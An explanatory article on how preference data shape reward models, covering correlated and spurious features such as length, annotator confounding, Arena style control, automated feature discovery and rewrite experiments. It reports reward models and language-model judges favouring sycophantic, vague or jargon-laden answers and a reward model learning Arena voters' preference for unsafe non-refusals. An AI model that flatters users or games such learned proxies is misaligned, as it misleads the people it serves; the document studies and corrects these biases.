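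The table also shows the share of comparisons in which the two features favour different outputs. If the gaps follow a bell curve with correlation $\rho$, this share is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$. A share of 10%, as in the example with 100 comparisons, corresponds to a correlation of 0.95.

| Correlation in training | Approximate share of pairs in conflict | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs only |
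|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by almost 7 points on conflicting pairs but hardly changed on pairs like the training data, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem. Correlation explains only part of the difference between the last two columns, because they differed by about 5 points even without it. Conflicting pairs are probably harder because an advantage on one feature partly cancels a disadvantage on the other.

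Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation between the two scores is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get without intervening. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the drop to a shortage of informative data. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the two scores disagree on some pairs, and enough of those pairs would reveal the right weights.

### People who write their own prompts

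*Confounding* means mistaking one effect for another. Correlated features can cause it, and so can having annotators write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, so the model writes answers full of jargon, which the experts like more than other people do. Their expertise therefore affects both which answers they compare and which one they choose.

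An invented example shows how far this can distort the result.

| | Experts | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all users | 20% | 80% |
| Conversations that offer a technical and a plain answer | 80% | 5% |
| Choose the technical answer when offered both | 80% | 30% |

If every user saw such a comparison, the technical answer would win 40% of the time. It wins 70% of the time in the collected data because experts supply four fifths of these comparisons. Collecting ten times as many conversations would leave the figure at 70%.

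When people disagree and their tastes also influence what they see, the average of their comparisons is wrong. In the hidden context problem discussed earlier, people only disagree, so a random sample of comparisons still gives the correct average of 40%, although the average doesn't show that there are two groups.

How much harm this does depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Among people whose questions lead to technical answers, 70% do prefer them. The error occurs when the reward model learns that technical language is better in general and applies this to everyone else's questions.

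The prompt can also be a confounder, since it affects both what the model writes and what people want. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one. Developers have a record of the prompt, so they can account for it. It is harder to account for influences that nobody recorded, or for labels that are missing for a reason connected with the choice. For example, users who dislike both answers may be more likely to skip the question.

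Assigning prompts to annotators at random removes the link between a person's tastes and the comparisons they see. If that is impossible, the developer can record relevant facts about each annotator and analyse groups of annotators separately. But some non-experts must still see technical answers, or there will be no evidence of what non-experts think of those answers.

### Helpful prompts and harmful prompts

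Anthropic's preference data from 2022 contain an extreme case of this confounding. Some people compared the helpfulness of answers to requests for assistance, and others compared the harmlessness of answers to prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour. The data therefore don't show which answer to an ordinary request someone focused on harmlessness would prefer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had filled this gap with synthetic labels that judge each pair by the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used them to build training sets of 30,000 examples in which the objective matched the type of prompt between 50% and 100% of the time. They compared three reward models:

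- The *base* model received the objective as an extra input.
- The *multihead* model computed one shared set of internal features and had a separate scoring layer for each objective.
- The *adversarial* model added a penalty if a second network could work out the objective from those internal features.

The table gives their accuracy on test pairs in which the objective did not match the prompt.

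| Matching share in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

A better model can learn more from mismatched examples, but it still needs some in its training data. The adversarial model did best whenever the training set contained some. When it contained none, as in the original dataset, all three models did little better than guessing, and the adversarial one came last. Making one example in ten a mismatch raised the adversarial model's accuracy by over 5 points.

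The researchers also gave the models each annotator's objective, which most developers don't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, since a choice alone doesn't show the objective behind it.

### How DPO comes to rely on a spurious feature

A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the data but isn't what the developer meant the label to measure. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) calculate how much weight DPO gives to such features. They assume that a score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes the scores only slightly.

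For one genuine feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, length, their result reduces to a short formula. For every comparison, subtract the rejected output's features from the chosen output's. Let $m_a$ and $m_l$ be the average differences in accuracy and length, $v_a$ and $v_l$ the averages of their squares, and $c$ the average of their product. Training then changes the weight on length by approximately

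$$w_l = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{v_a m_l - c\, m_a}{v_a v_l - c^2}$$

Each of the two terms in the numerator can make the model rely on a spurious feature. Moya and colleagues call the term with $m_l$ *mean spurious bias*. If chosen outputs are longer than rejected ones on average, the first training step raises the weight on length. They call the term with $c$ *correlation leakage*. If accuracy and length vary together, some of the weight that belongs to accuracy ends up on length, even when chosen and rejected outputs have the same average length. The leaked weight can be negative, in which case the model learns to penalise length.

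### When the two routes cancel out

According to the theorem, this reliance arises "generically", meaning always except when the two terms cancel exactly. This exception matters because it includes the ideal annotator.

If annotators in the same 100 comparisons ignore length, they might pick the more accurate output 75% of the time. Each feature's difference is +1 if the chosen output has more of it and −1 if it has less. The differences then average 0.5 for accuracy and 0.4 for length, their squares both average 1, and their product averages 0.8. The numerator of length's weight is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. Chosen outputs are longer on average only because more accurate outputs tend to be longer, so with enough data and training the fit gives length almost no weight.

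However, the fit can do so only if the model detects accuracy perfectly. Suppose it identifies the more accurate output 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to length. Even with unlimited data, the best Bradley-Terry fit then gives length a weight of 0.71 and accuracy only 0.32, although the annotators ignored length. This happens because length is easy to measure and carries information about accuracy that the model would otherwise miss.

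The cancellation also takes time, because the first training steps depend only on the average differences. Moya and colleagues simulated annotators who respond only to the genuine features. The weights on the spurious features rose above the values the theory predicted, then fell, but were still too high when training ended. A briefly trained model may therefore keep some reliance on spurious features that longer training would have removed.

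Annotators sometimes do reward a feature the developer considers spurious, as a reader objected in the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the same research. If annotators choose what looks good at a glance, a model that learns to look good is fitting their labels correctly. No analysis of those labels alone could show that the developer wanted something else.

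### Why more data from the same source does not help

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that more comparisons don't remove the reliance, because both routes depend only on the distribution the training pairs come from. In the formula, $m_l$ and $c$ are averages over that distribution, so a larger sample gives more precise estimates of them but doesn't bring them closer to zero.

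The original paper splits the model's shortfall after deployment into two parts. The estimation error comes from having a limited sample, and its main term halves each time the dataset quadruples. The shift error occurs when the relationship between features and quality changes from training to deployment, and it doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. If that relationship doesn't change, relying on a spurious feature does no harm.

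Moya and colleagues tested this on a small neural network, using artificial data in which the spurious features favoured the worse option after training. The network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. According to the post, that figure stayed the same as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

Another experiment used DPO to train a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details such as lobby size and number of employees had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in the training data.

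| Relation between irrelevant details and quality in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92% |
| None | 74% |
| Reversed | 64% |

The model still chose correctly more than half the time when the correlation was reversed, so it had also learned something about the genuine features. Adding constructed ties, pairs of equally good outputs that differ only in irrelevant features, reduced the damage. Because the hotels were artificial and the correlation was far stronger than the 0.63 in UltraFeedback, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how much damage it does in ordinary preference data.

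More data does help with the other problem, having too few conflicting pairs. In the example with 100 comparisons, a larger sample would narrow the interval around accuracy's win rate. Frauen and colleagues separate the two problems by asking first whether the answer can be learned from the data at all, and then how precisely. In their example, an AI judge favours long responses and nobody has collected unbiased human labels, so having it judge more responses makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

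### Whether ranking more outputs helps

A ranking of several outputs contains more information than a single comparison, but it can still leave unclear which feature the annotator preferred. Suppose an annotator ranks three answers to the flu question, from best to worst: a correct one of three paragraphs, a partly correct one of one paragraph, and a wrong one of a single line. The ranking implies three pairs, and all three fit both "more accurate is better" and "longer is better". Adding a correct answer of only one line could help separate the two explanations. If the annotator ranks it above the partly correct paragraph, length alone can't explain the order.

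Extra outputs help show which feature earned the label if they break the correlation between features. Outputs drawn in the same way as the first two tend to repeat that correlation. When two features have a correlation of 0.95, they favour different outputs in about 10% of pairs, whether the pairs come from separate comparisons or from rankings of nine outputs.

If accuracy and length vary equally and have a correlation of 0.95, the labels contain 39 times as much Fisher information about the sum of the two features' weights as about the difference. The ratio is the same for pairs and for rankings of any length, because a ranking increases the information about every weight and every combination of weights by the same factor. For a ranking of nine equally good outputs, that factor is 12.3 relative to one pairwise label, as given earlier.

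The table compares how much different sets of outputs reveal about the difference between the two weights.

| What the annotator judges | Information, relative to one ordinary pair |
|---|---|
| One ordinary pair | 1 |
| Ranking of four ordinary outputs | 3.8 |
| Ranking of nine ordinary outputs | 12.3 |
| One pair in which the more accurate output is shorter, by one standard deviation on each feature | 20 |

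A single well-chosen pair reveals more about which feature matters than a ranking of nine ordinary outputs, and takes far less time to judge.

Ordinary sampling is unlikely to produce a pair like the one in the last row. When two features are strongly correlated, the pairs that break the pattern usually do so only slightly, with one output a little more accurate and a little shorter than the other.

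Longer rankings don't remove the confounding that arises when annotators write their own prompts. An expert who asks a technical question and ranks nine technical answers supplies more labels, but they all come from the same unrepresentative person. A ranking also doesn't show which part of the text mattered, because the annotator still puts whole answers in order. To find out, a developer has to compare outputs that differ in only one passage, or ask the annotator to point to the part that mattered.

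## Finding which features annotators rewarded in data already collected

A developer who has a preference dataset can look for the features that annotators rewarded without buying new labels. The simplest method is to measure some features of both outputs in every pair and fit a regression that predicts the choice from the differences. Newer methods find the features automatically, or rewrite an output to change one feature and test whether the preference changes. Annotators tend to choose longer and better-formatted answers in several large datasets, but whether they reward jokes or refusals depends on the dataset.

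### Regressing the choice on the differences

The developer first turns each feature into a number. A few lines of code can count words, headings or apologies, and a language model can grade qualities that are harder to count, such as politeness. The regression then predicts the choice from the gaps:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \dots + \beta_m d_m)$$

Here $d_k$ is output A's value for feature $k$ minus output B's. This is the Bradley-Terry model with each output's score written as a weighted sum of its measured features. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the change in the log-odds of choosing A when $d_k$ rises by one unit and the other feature differences stay the same.

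Adding a feature to a regression can change another feature's coefficient a lot. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons, the more accurate output was usually also the longer one. A developer who had never measured accuracy would regress on length alone and get a coefficient of 1.73, which predicts that the longer output wins 85% of the time. Adding accuracy cuts the length coefficient to 0.90, which predicts that the longer of two equally accurate outputs wins 71% of the time.

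Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, applied the method to PRISM, where people rated up to four answers to each opening prompt from 1 to 100. The researchers computed twelve features from the text of 29,347 answers and compared answers only within the same conversation, so differences between prompts or between people could not produce the result. The regression also controlled for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position on the screen.

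| Feature | How the researchers measured it | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity of meaning between answer and prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Number of list, heading and bold lines | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of cut-off text, repetition and similar defects | +1.58 |
| Caution | Number of caveat phrases | +0.05 |
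| Refusal | Number of refusal or "I am an AI" phrases | −2.14 |

Length had the largest coefficient but explained little of what people liked. Ratings within one conversation typically spanned 52 points. Model identity and screen position explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. In later turns, where people compared two answers from the same model, longer answers still scored 1.84 points higher per standard deviation of length. The weights from the opening turn predicted the preferred answer in only 54.8% of those pairs.

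### When the measurement misses the quality

A regression can hold a quality fixed only if the developer has measured it well. Chen and colleagues used the density of numbers and capitalised words as a proxy for how informative an answer was. This proxy had almost no relation to how factual and informative participants said the answers were, while length was more clearly related to those judgements. Some of the coefficient on length may therefore reflect information that the proxy missed, and readers who rewarded long answers may have been rewarding what they took to be substance.

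A second result casts doubt on the text measures as stand-ins for the qualities people care about. Before their conversations, participants had rated how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. Those who cared more about a quality did not reliably give more weight to its text measure, but they did give higher ratings to models that *other* participants had perceived as strong on that quality. If the researchers had tested only the text measures, they might have concluded that people don't know what they want.

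### Style control on Arena

Arena uses the same kind of regression to rank models. If visitors vote for long, well-formatted answers, a model can climb the leaderboard by writing more. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, therefore added style to the Bradley-Terry regression behind the rankings:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s\Big)$$

The $\beta$ terms are the scores of the two models, and each $\gamma_s$ is the effect of one style difference $z_s$. In Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the style features are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. They divide the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, so a 20-token gap becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

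Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and A's answers average 600 tokens and B's average 400. The length difference is 0.2. If the coefficient on length is 1, length accounts for 0.20 of the 0.41 log-odds in A's favour, and A would win about 55% of votes if the answers were equally long. The regression can estimate that coefficient because the length difference varies from prompt to prompt, while each model's score stays the same.

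Li and colleagues found that length was the dominant style factor and formatting had a much smaller effect. When they controlled for both, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. These changes show that style had been affecting the rankings.

Style control can also overcorrect. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational and give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Because the regression doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, style control may penalise models that reason at length.

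Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard switched its default to the version without style control in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A length coefficient estimated on one kind of prompt may therefore be wrong for another. Within PRISM, Chen and colleagues also found that length counted for more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial.

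Some influences on a vote are unrelated to the text. In 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons, and found that these votes favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Developers can include such terms when analysing their own data with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package used for Arena's rankings.

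### Finding features nobody listed in advance

Style control works only for features that someone thought to measure. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that first finds features and then tests which of them predict the labels.

It starts with an *embedding* of each output, a list of 1,536 numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values. Subtracting B's embedding from A's gives a list of numbers that describes how the two outputs differ, but no single number in it means anything to a person. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, therefore learns to rebuild each difference from a few reusable parts:

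$$e_A - e_B \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j v_j$$

The 32 parts $v_j$ are the same for the whole dataset, and the values $z_j$ show how much each part contributes to a given pair. The network must set most of these values to zero, leaving about four active features per pair. This makes each part more likely to capture one recognisable difference, such as the use of emojis. A positive value means A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B has more.

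The researchers next name each feature. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of the feature and describes what distinguishes the outputs. A smaller model then reads only the description and marks which output fits it better in 300 other pairs. If its marks don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers drop the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed this check. The average correlation across all 32 was only 0.33, so a description such as "refuses user's request" is a rough summary of what the feature responds to.

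Finally, a regression predicts the choice from one feature and the difference in word count $\ell$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Movva and colleagues convert the result into a change in win rate, which compares pairs where A has more of the feature with pairs where B has more, at the same length difference. Each regression includes only one of the 32 features, so it doesn't control for the others. If refusals tend to lack formatting, for example, the result for each feature may include some of the other's effect. The researchers checked one such overlap in Arena's votes and found that voters disliked answers that avoided sexual content even when the regression also controlled for refusals.

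### What a dataset can measure and what its annotators preferred

The autoencoder does not use the labels. Its features describe what Movva and colleagues call *measurable preferences*, the differences between outputs that annotators had a chance to judge. *Expressed preferences* are the features that predict which output annotators chose. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the dataset cannot show whether annotators prefer formality, however many labels it contains.

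A developer can check which preferences a set of answers can measure before paying for labels. In PRISM, which sampled answers from 21 models, many features concerned whether an answer engaged with a topic such as abortion at all. In Community Alignment, which asked one model for deliberately varied answers, they concerned the content, such as whether the answer gave practical steps or advice on mindset, or suggested luxury or budget travel. Annotators got the same instructions in both datasets, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers produced the answers.

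### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and measured how well the features predicted the choices. They used *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen win gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen loss. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model with 3 billion parameters, so they captured about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

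Results varied widely around this average. On Arena, the features reached 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the list explains nearly everything the reward model could predict. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the features reached 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the list is missing most of what decided those choices.

The method will tend to miss accuracy because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. The researchers therefore removed maths, coding and other questions with objective answers. The method would also be a poor way to find out whether accuracy decided the comparison of the two flu answers.

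Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose an answer, which allows an independent check. In 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged whether the annotator's reason matched any of the pair's four most active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. A reason and a feature counted as a match if they concerned the same topic, even if they pointed in opposite directions. The result suggests that the features often concern things annotators noticed, but it doesn't test whether the regression gets the direction of the preference right.

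### What annotators rewarded in five datasets

The table gives some of the largest results, in percentage points of win rate with length held fixed.

| Dataset | A feature that went with winning | A feature that went with losing |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
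| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | A neutral tone without swearing (+14) | Engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply (+44) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| Reddit | A concise, direct answer (+31) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |

Movva and colleagues compared the datasets by having a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Formatting and directness helped in most of the datasets, but other features raised the win rate in some and lowered it in others. Flippant jokes raised it on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in Anthropic's data. An informal tone helped on Arena but lowered the win rate more than any other feature in PRISM. Reddit users rewarded answers that stressed harms and drawbacks, but annotators in Community Alignment disliked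 such answers.

Developers often train on a mixture of such datasets. Opposite preferences may then cancel out, or the model may learn whichever one more pairs support. The reversals don't show that the groups of people have opposite tastes, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and outputs, and the Reddit labels come from upvotes on comments that people wrote for each other. A joke that people welcome under a Reddit post may be out of place in reply to a request for help.

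A coefficient can be misleading when read literally. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Judging by the examples, annotators were probably rejecting these answers because they were irrelevant. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand clothes for the sake of the planet. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to mark down sustainability where the user has asked about it.

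Averages can also hide disagreement between annotators. Most people in Community Alignment preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's taste for lists from 16 of their conversations raised the AUC on their other conversations by about 1.1%. In PRISM, people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. But no kind of personal information improved Chen and colleagues' predictions by more than 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average participant improved them by 1.11 points. Chen and colleagues had about six conversations per person, which was too few to estimate individual tastes well.

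### Relabelling the refusals

Arena voters' dislike of refusals has consequences for safety. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest values of that feature and found that, usually, one answer had rightly refused a harmful or sexual request and voters had chosen the other. They flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs, trained a reward model on the relabelled data and tested it on RewardBench 2, where it has to pick the best of several answers.

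| Training labels | Accuracy on safety questions |
|---|---|
| Original Arena votes | 8.9% |
| 1,000 votes flipped | 46.2% |
| Guessing | 25% |

Accuracy on other subjects, including maths and following instructions, did not change significantly. The original model did far worse than guessing on the safety questions, so it had learned the voters' preference for unsafe answers well. The corrected model still got more than half of those questions wrong.

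Flipping labels replaces the voters' preferences with the developer's, which may be justified when voters reward harmful content. This choice also affects evaluation. When the researchers recalculated Arena's rankings with the flipped votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### Principles written by a language model

A developer can also ask a language model why annotators chose as they did. In Constitutional AI, a model labels pairs using written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this by looking for a short list of principles, a *constitution*, that a model can use to reproduce existing labels.

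A language model first reads individual pairs with their labels and proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles by their embeddings and keeps one from each group. A model then tests each remaining principle on every pair in the dataset, recording which output better fits the principle or that the principle isn't relevant. The algorithm drops principles that apply to few pairs or mostly disagree with the labels, and the best of the rest form the constitution.

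The testing step is essential because an explanation that sounds plausible for one pair may fail on others. Findeis and colleagues showed this with a dataset whose labels they reversed, so that the worse output always counted as the winner. GPT-4o matched 66% of the labels on new pairs when given a constitution derived from 65 of the reversed pairs, compared with 27% without a constitution. In a similar experiment with GPT-3.5, performance fell to chance when they left out the tests.

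They also used the method to look for biases in three datasets. The table shows how often annotators chose the output that fitted a principle, among pairs to which the principle applied.

| Principle: select the response that ... | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57% | 58% |
| provides a numbered list | 62% | 72% |
| is overly general and vague | 27% | 26% |
| emphasises neutrality over providing information | 41% | 58% |

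The last row shows another preference that reverses between datasets. In AlpacaEval, the third dataset, numbered lists won 73% of the time, while lengthy answers won only 52%. These win rates aren't adjusted for other features. Answers with numbered lists may also be longer and more complete, which may explain part of the 62% on Arena.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods using the ten leading features from each on each of five datasets. With length held fixed, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles also did not capture Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers and formatting. However, counting significant features favours a method that produces many specific, distinct ones, and when the researchers put both sets into one regression, each contributed information the other lacked. The principles tended to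 be broader, and people can read and edit them without understanding autoencoders.

Neither method can prove that annotators used the features it finds. Findeis and colleagues point out that several quite different constitutions may reproduce the same labels equally well. Someone could therefore choose the constitution that supports what they want to believe about the annotators.

### Rewriting an output to change one feature

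All these methods analyse pairs that differ in many features at once. They also describe the labels, and a reward model trained on those labels may have learned something else. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) looks inside the reward model and finds features that respond, for example, to mathematical reasoning or to questions of privacy. A more direct test is to change one feature of an output and see whether the preference changes.

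Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features this way: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and *sycophancy*, which means excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to contain more of it. The model might also fix the answer's grammar or make it sound more like a machine, which would make a comparison with the original unfair. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the new version to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. Because the model had rewritten both versions, its habits should affect them about equally.

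Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice was taken as the human preference. The researchers compared these choices with those of four open reward models and three language models used as judges. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For the reward models, disagreement exceeded 50% on vagueness and jargon, which they favored much more than people did. Disagreement was lowest on structure, at 12.6%, because people and reward models both strongly preferred lists.

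For sycophancy, the language-model judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it at roughly the same rate as people but disagreed with them on 40.6% of individual pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable when people split evenly. Having a second panel of people judge the same pairs would show how much of that disagreement comes from faults in the models and how much from noise in the human judgments.

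In these pairs, the correlation between a feature's presence and the choice averaged −0.12 across features for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Since people clearly liked lists, they must on average have disliked the other four changes, even though longer answers did well in the regressions. The likely reason is that a naturally longer answer often contains more information, whereas these rewrites were meant to add words without adding substance.

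### When a rewrite changes more than one thing

The rewrites did not always change only the intended feature. One original answer says in a single sentence that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, mentions the stress hormone cortisol, and hedges the claim by describing what people "may experience". These changes make it more specific, more technical and less certain, so a judge may prefer it for the practical detail or reject it for the jargon.

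Rewriting twice cancels habits that affect both versions, such as a tendency to tidy the grammar, but it doesn't remove the cortisol, which appears only in the version with more of the feature. A developer can catch some of these changes by measuring the other features in both versions and discarding pairs in which those features differ.

The test also covers only the features the researchers chose, and only single questions in English. Sycophancy may work differently in a long conversation, where a model has more chances to agree with the user's opinions.

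### Adding training data to correct a reward model

To find the source of four reward models' preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the models' shared training dataset. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. The researchers think the reward models amplified modest imbalances like these into much stronger preferences.

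Their correction adds pairs in which the feature loses. They take existing pairs where neither answer has the feature and have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, keeping the original chosen answer as the winner. The two answers still differ in quality and much else, so a single new pair doesn't isolate the feature, but across the dataset the feature now appears more often in losing answers. They then train the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Arena.

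| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the general test RewardBench hardly changed. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The correction worked where the reward models had favoured a feature far more than people did. It made matters slightly worse for structure and sycophancy, which the models had not favoured more than people did. If a feature always appears in the losing answer, the model learns to penalise it, even if readers like it. Before adding such pairs, a developer should collect human judgements on a sample of rewrites to confirm that the reward model overvalues the feature.

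## Building comparisons that isolate one feature

In ordinary samples, features such as accuracy and length tend to occur together, and analysing the labels afterwards can only partly separate their effects on the choice. A developer who is still collecting labels can build comparisons where only one feature differs, or where several vary independently. The table lists the designs from simplest to most controlled.

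| Design | What it separates | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random display order | Position on the screen from the text | Features that occur together in the outputs |
| Randomly assigned prompts | Annotators' tastes from the outputs they see | Features that occur together in the outputs |
| Outputs matched for length and format | Length and format from everything else | Features nobody matched |
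| Minimal pairs | One edited feature from the rest of the text | Side effects of the edit |
| Several features varied independently | Each feature from the others | Unnatural combinations |

### Randomising and matching

The developer randomises display order by tossing a coin for each pair to decide which output goes on the left. Annotators may still favour the left, but this helps inaccurate outputs as often as accurate ones. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, took the same precaution with a reward model that reads both outputs together, since such a model could learn to favour one position.

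Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the gold standard as a randomised experiment that distributes prompts and outputs across a representative group of people. But many people would then judge answers to questions they would never ask, and someone who can't check a drug dose may choose by tone. Randomising within a group, such as nurses, avoids this, but the results apply only to that group.

Randomisation doesn't change the outputs, so if accurate answers are usually long, they are still long whoever reads them. The developer can deal with this by sampling several outputs per prompt and keeping pairs of similar length and format. Length is a natural feature to match because it had the largest coefficient in Chen and colleagues' regression on PRISM.

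Matching requires extra samples but no rewriting. Suppose log length has a standard deviation of 0.3 among answers to the same prompt. About 19% of random pairs then differ in length by less than 10%, so the 15 pairs formed from six samples include about three matched pairs.

Matching answers on length also changes what the comparison measures. A complete answer often has to be longer than an incomplete one, so a matched pair may compare a terse complete answer with a padded incomplete one. The label then shows which answer makes better use of the same length, but not whether users would welcome a longer answer that covers more.

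### Minimal pairs

In a *minimal pair*, the two outputs are identical except for one edit. For the flu question, the developer could keep the friendly three-paragraph answer and change only the sentence about antibiotics, so that one version says they don't work on viruses and the other says they do. Length, tone and layout stay the same, so they can't explain the choice.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a large set of such edits, built to test methods for explaining text classifiers. Crowdworkers rewrote restaurant reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, became negative or disappeared from the text. This turned 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. Five other workers then rated each text from one to five stars and labelled it on all four aspects. The aspect labels show whether an edit changed anything besides its target.

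In the paper's simplified example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about the waiter gets four stars. Calling the lobster terrible instead lowers the rating to two stars, and not mentioning it lowers the rating to three. The same distinction is useful for model outputs, because a false claim and a missing one may lower an answer's rating by different amounts.

A minimal pair also draws attention to the edit. An annotator who would miss a wrong date in a long answer may spot it when everything else is the same. This helps when training a reward model to penalize wrong dates. But a developer who wants to know how much wrong dates influence ordinary choices will probably get too high an estimate from such pairs.

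### A two-by-two set

A minimal pair shows the effect of a feature in one text. Length might help an accurate answer by adding useful detail and hurt an inaccurate one by adding more errors. To test this, the developer needs both accurate and inaccurate answers, each in a long and a short version.

An annotator who sees only the accurate long answer and the inaccurate short one may choose the first for its accuracy, its length, or both. All four rankings below are consistent with that choice.

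| Ranking, best to worst | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Accurate long, accurate short, inaccurate long, inaccurate short | Accuracy matters more, and length helps |
| Accurate long, inaccurate long, accurate short, inaccurate short | Length matters more, and accuracy helps |
| Accurate short, accurate long, inaccurate short, inaccurate long | Accuracy matters more, and length hurts |
| Accurate long, accurate short, inaccurate short, inaccurate long | Accuracy matters more, and length helps only accurate answers |

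The last row is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. One ranking can reveal an interaction this strong, because the effect of length changes direction. Measuring the size of the effects takes many rankings and a fitted model. Suppose a Plackett-Luce fit gives these scores:

| | Long | Short | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Inaccurate | −1 | 0 | −1 |
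| Effect of accuracy | +4 | +2 | |

On average, accuracy adds 3 points and length adds nothing. A regression without an interaction term would therefore make annotators appear to ignore length, when they reward it in accurate answers and penalise it in inaccurate ones.

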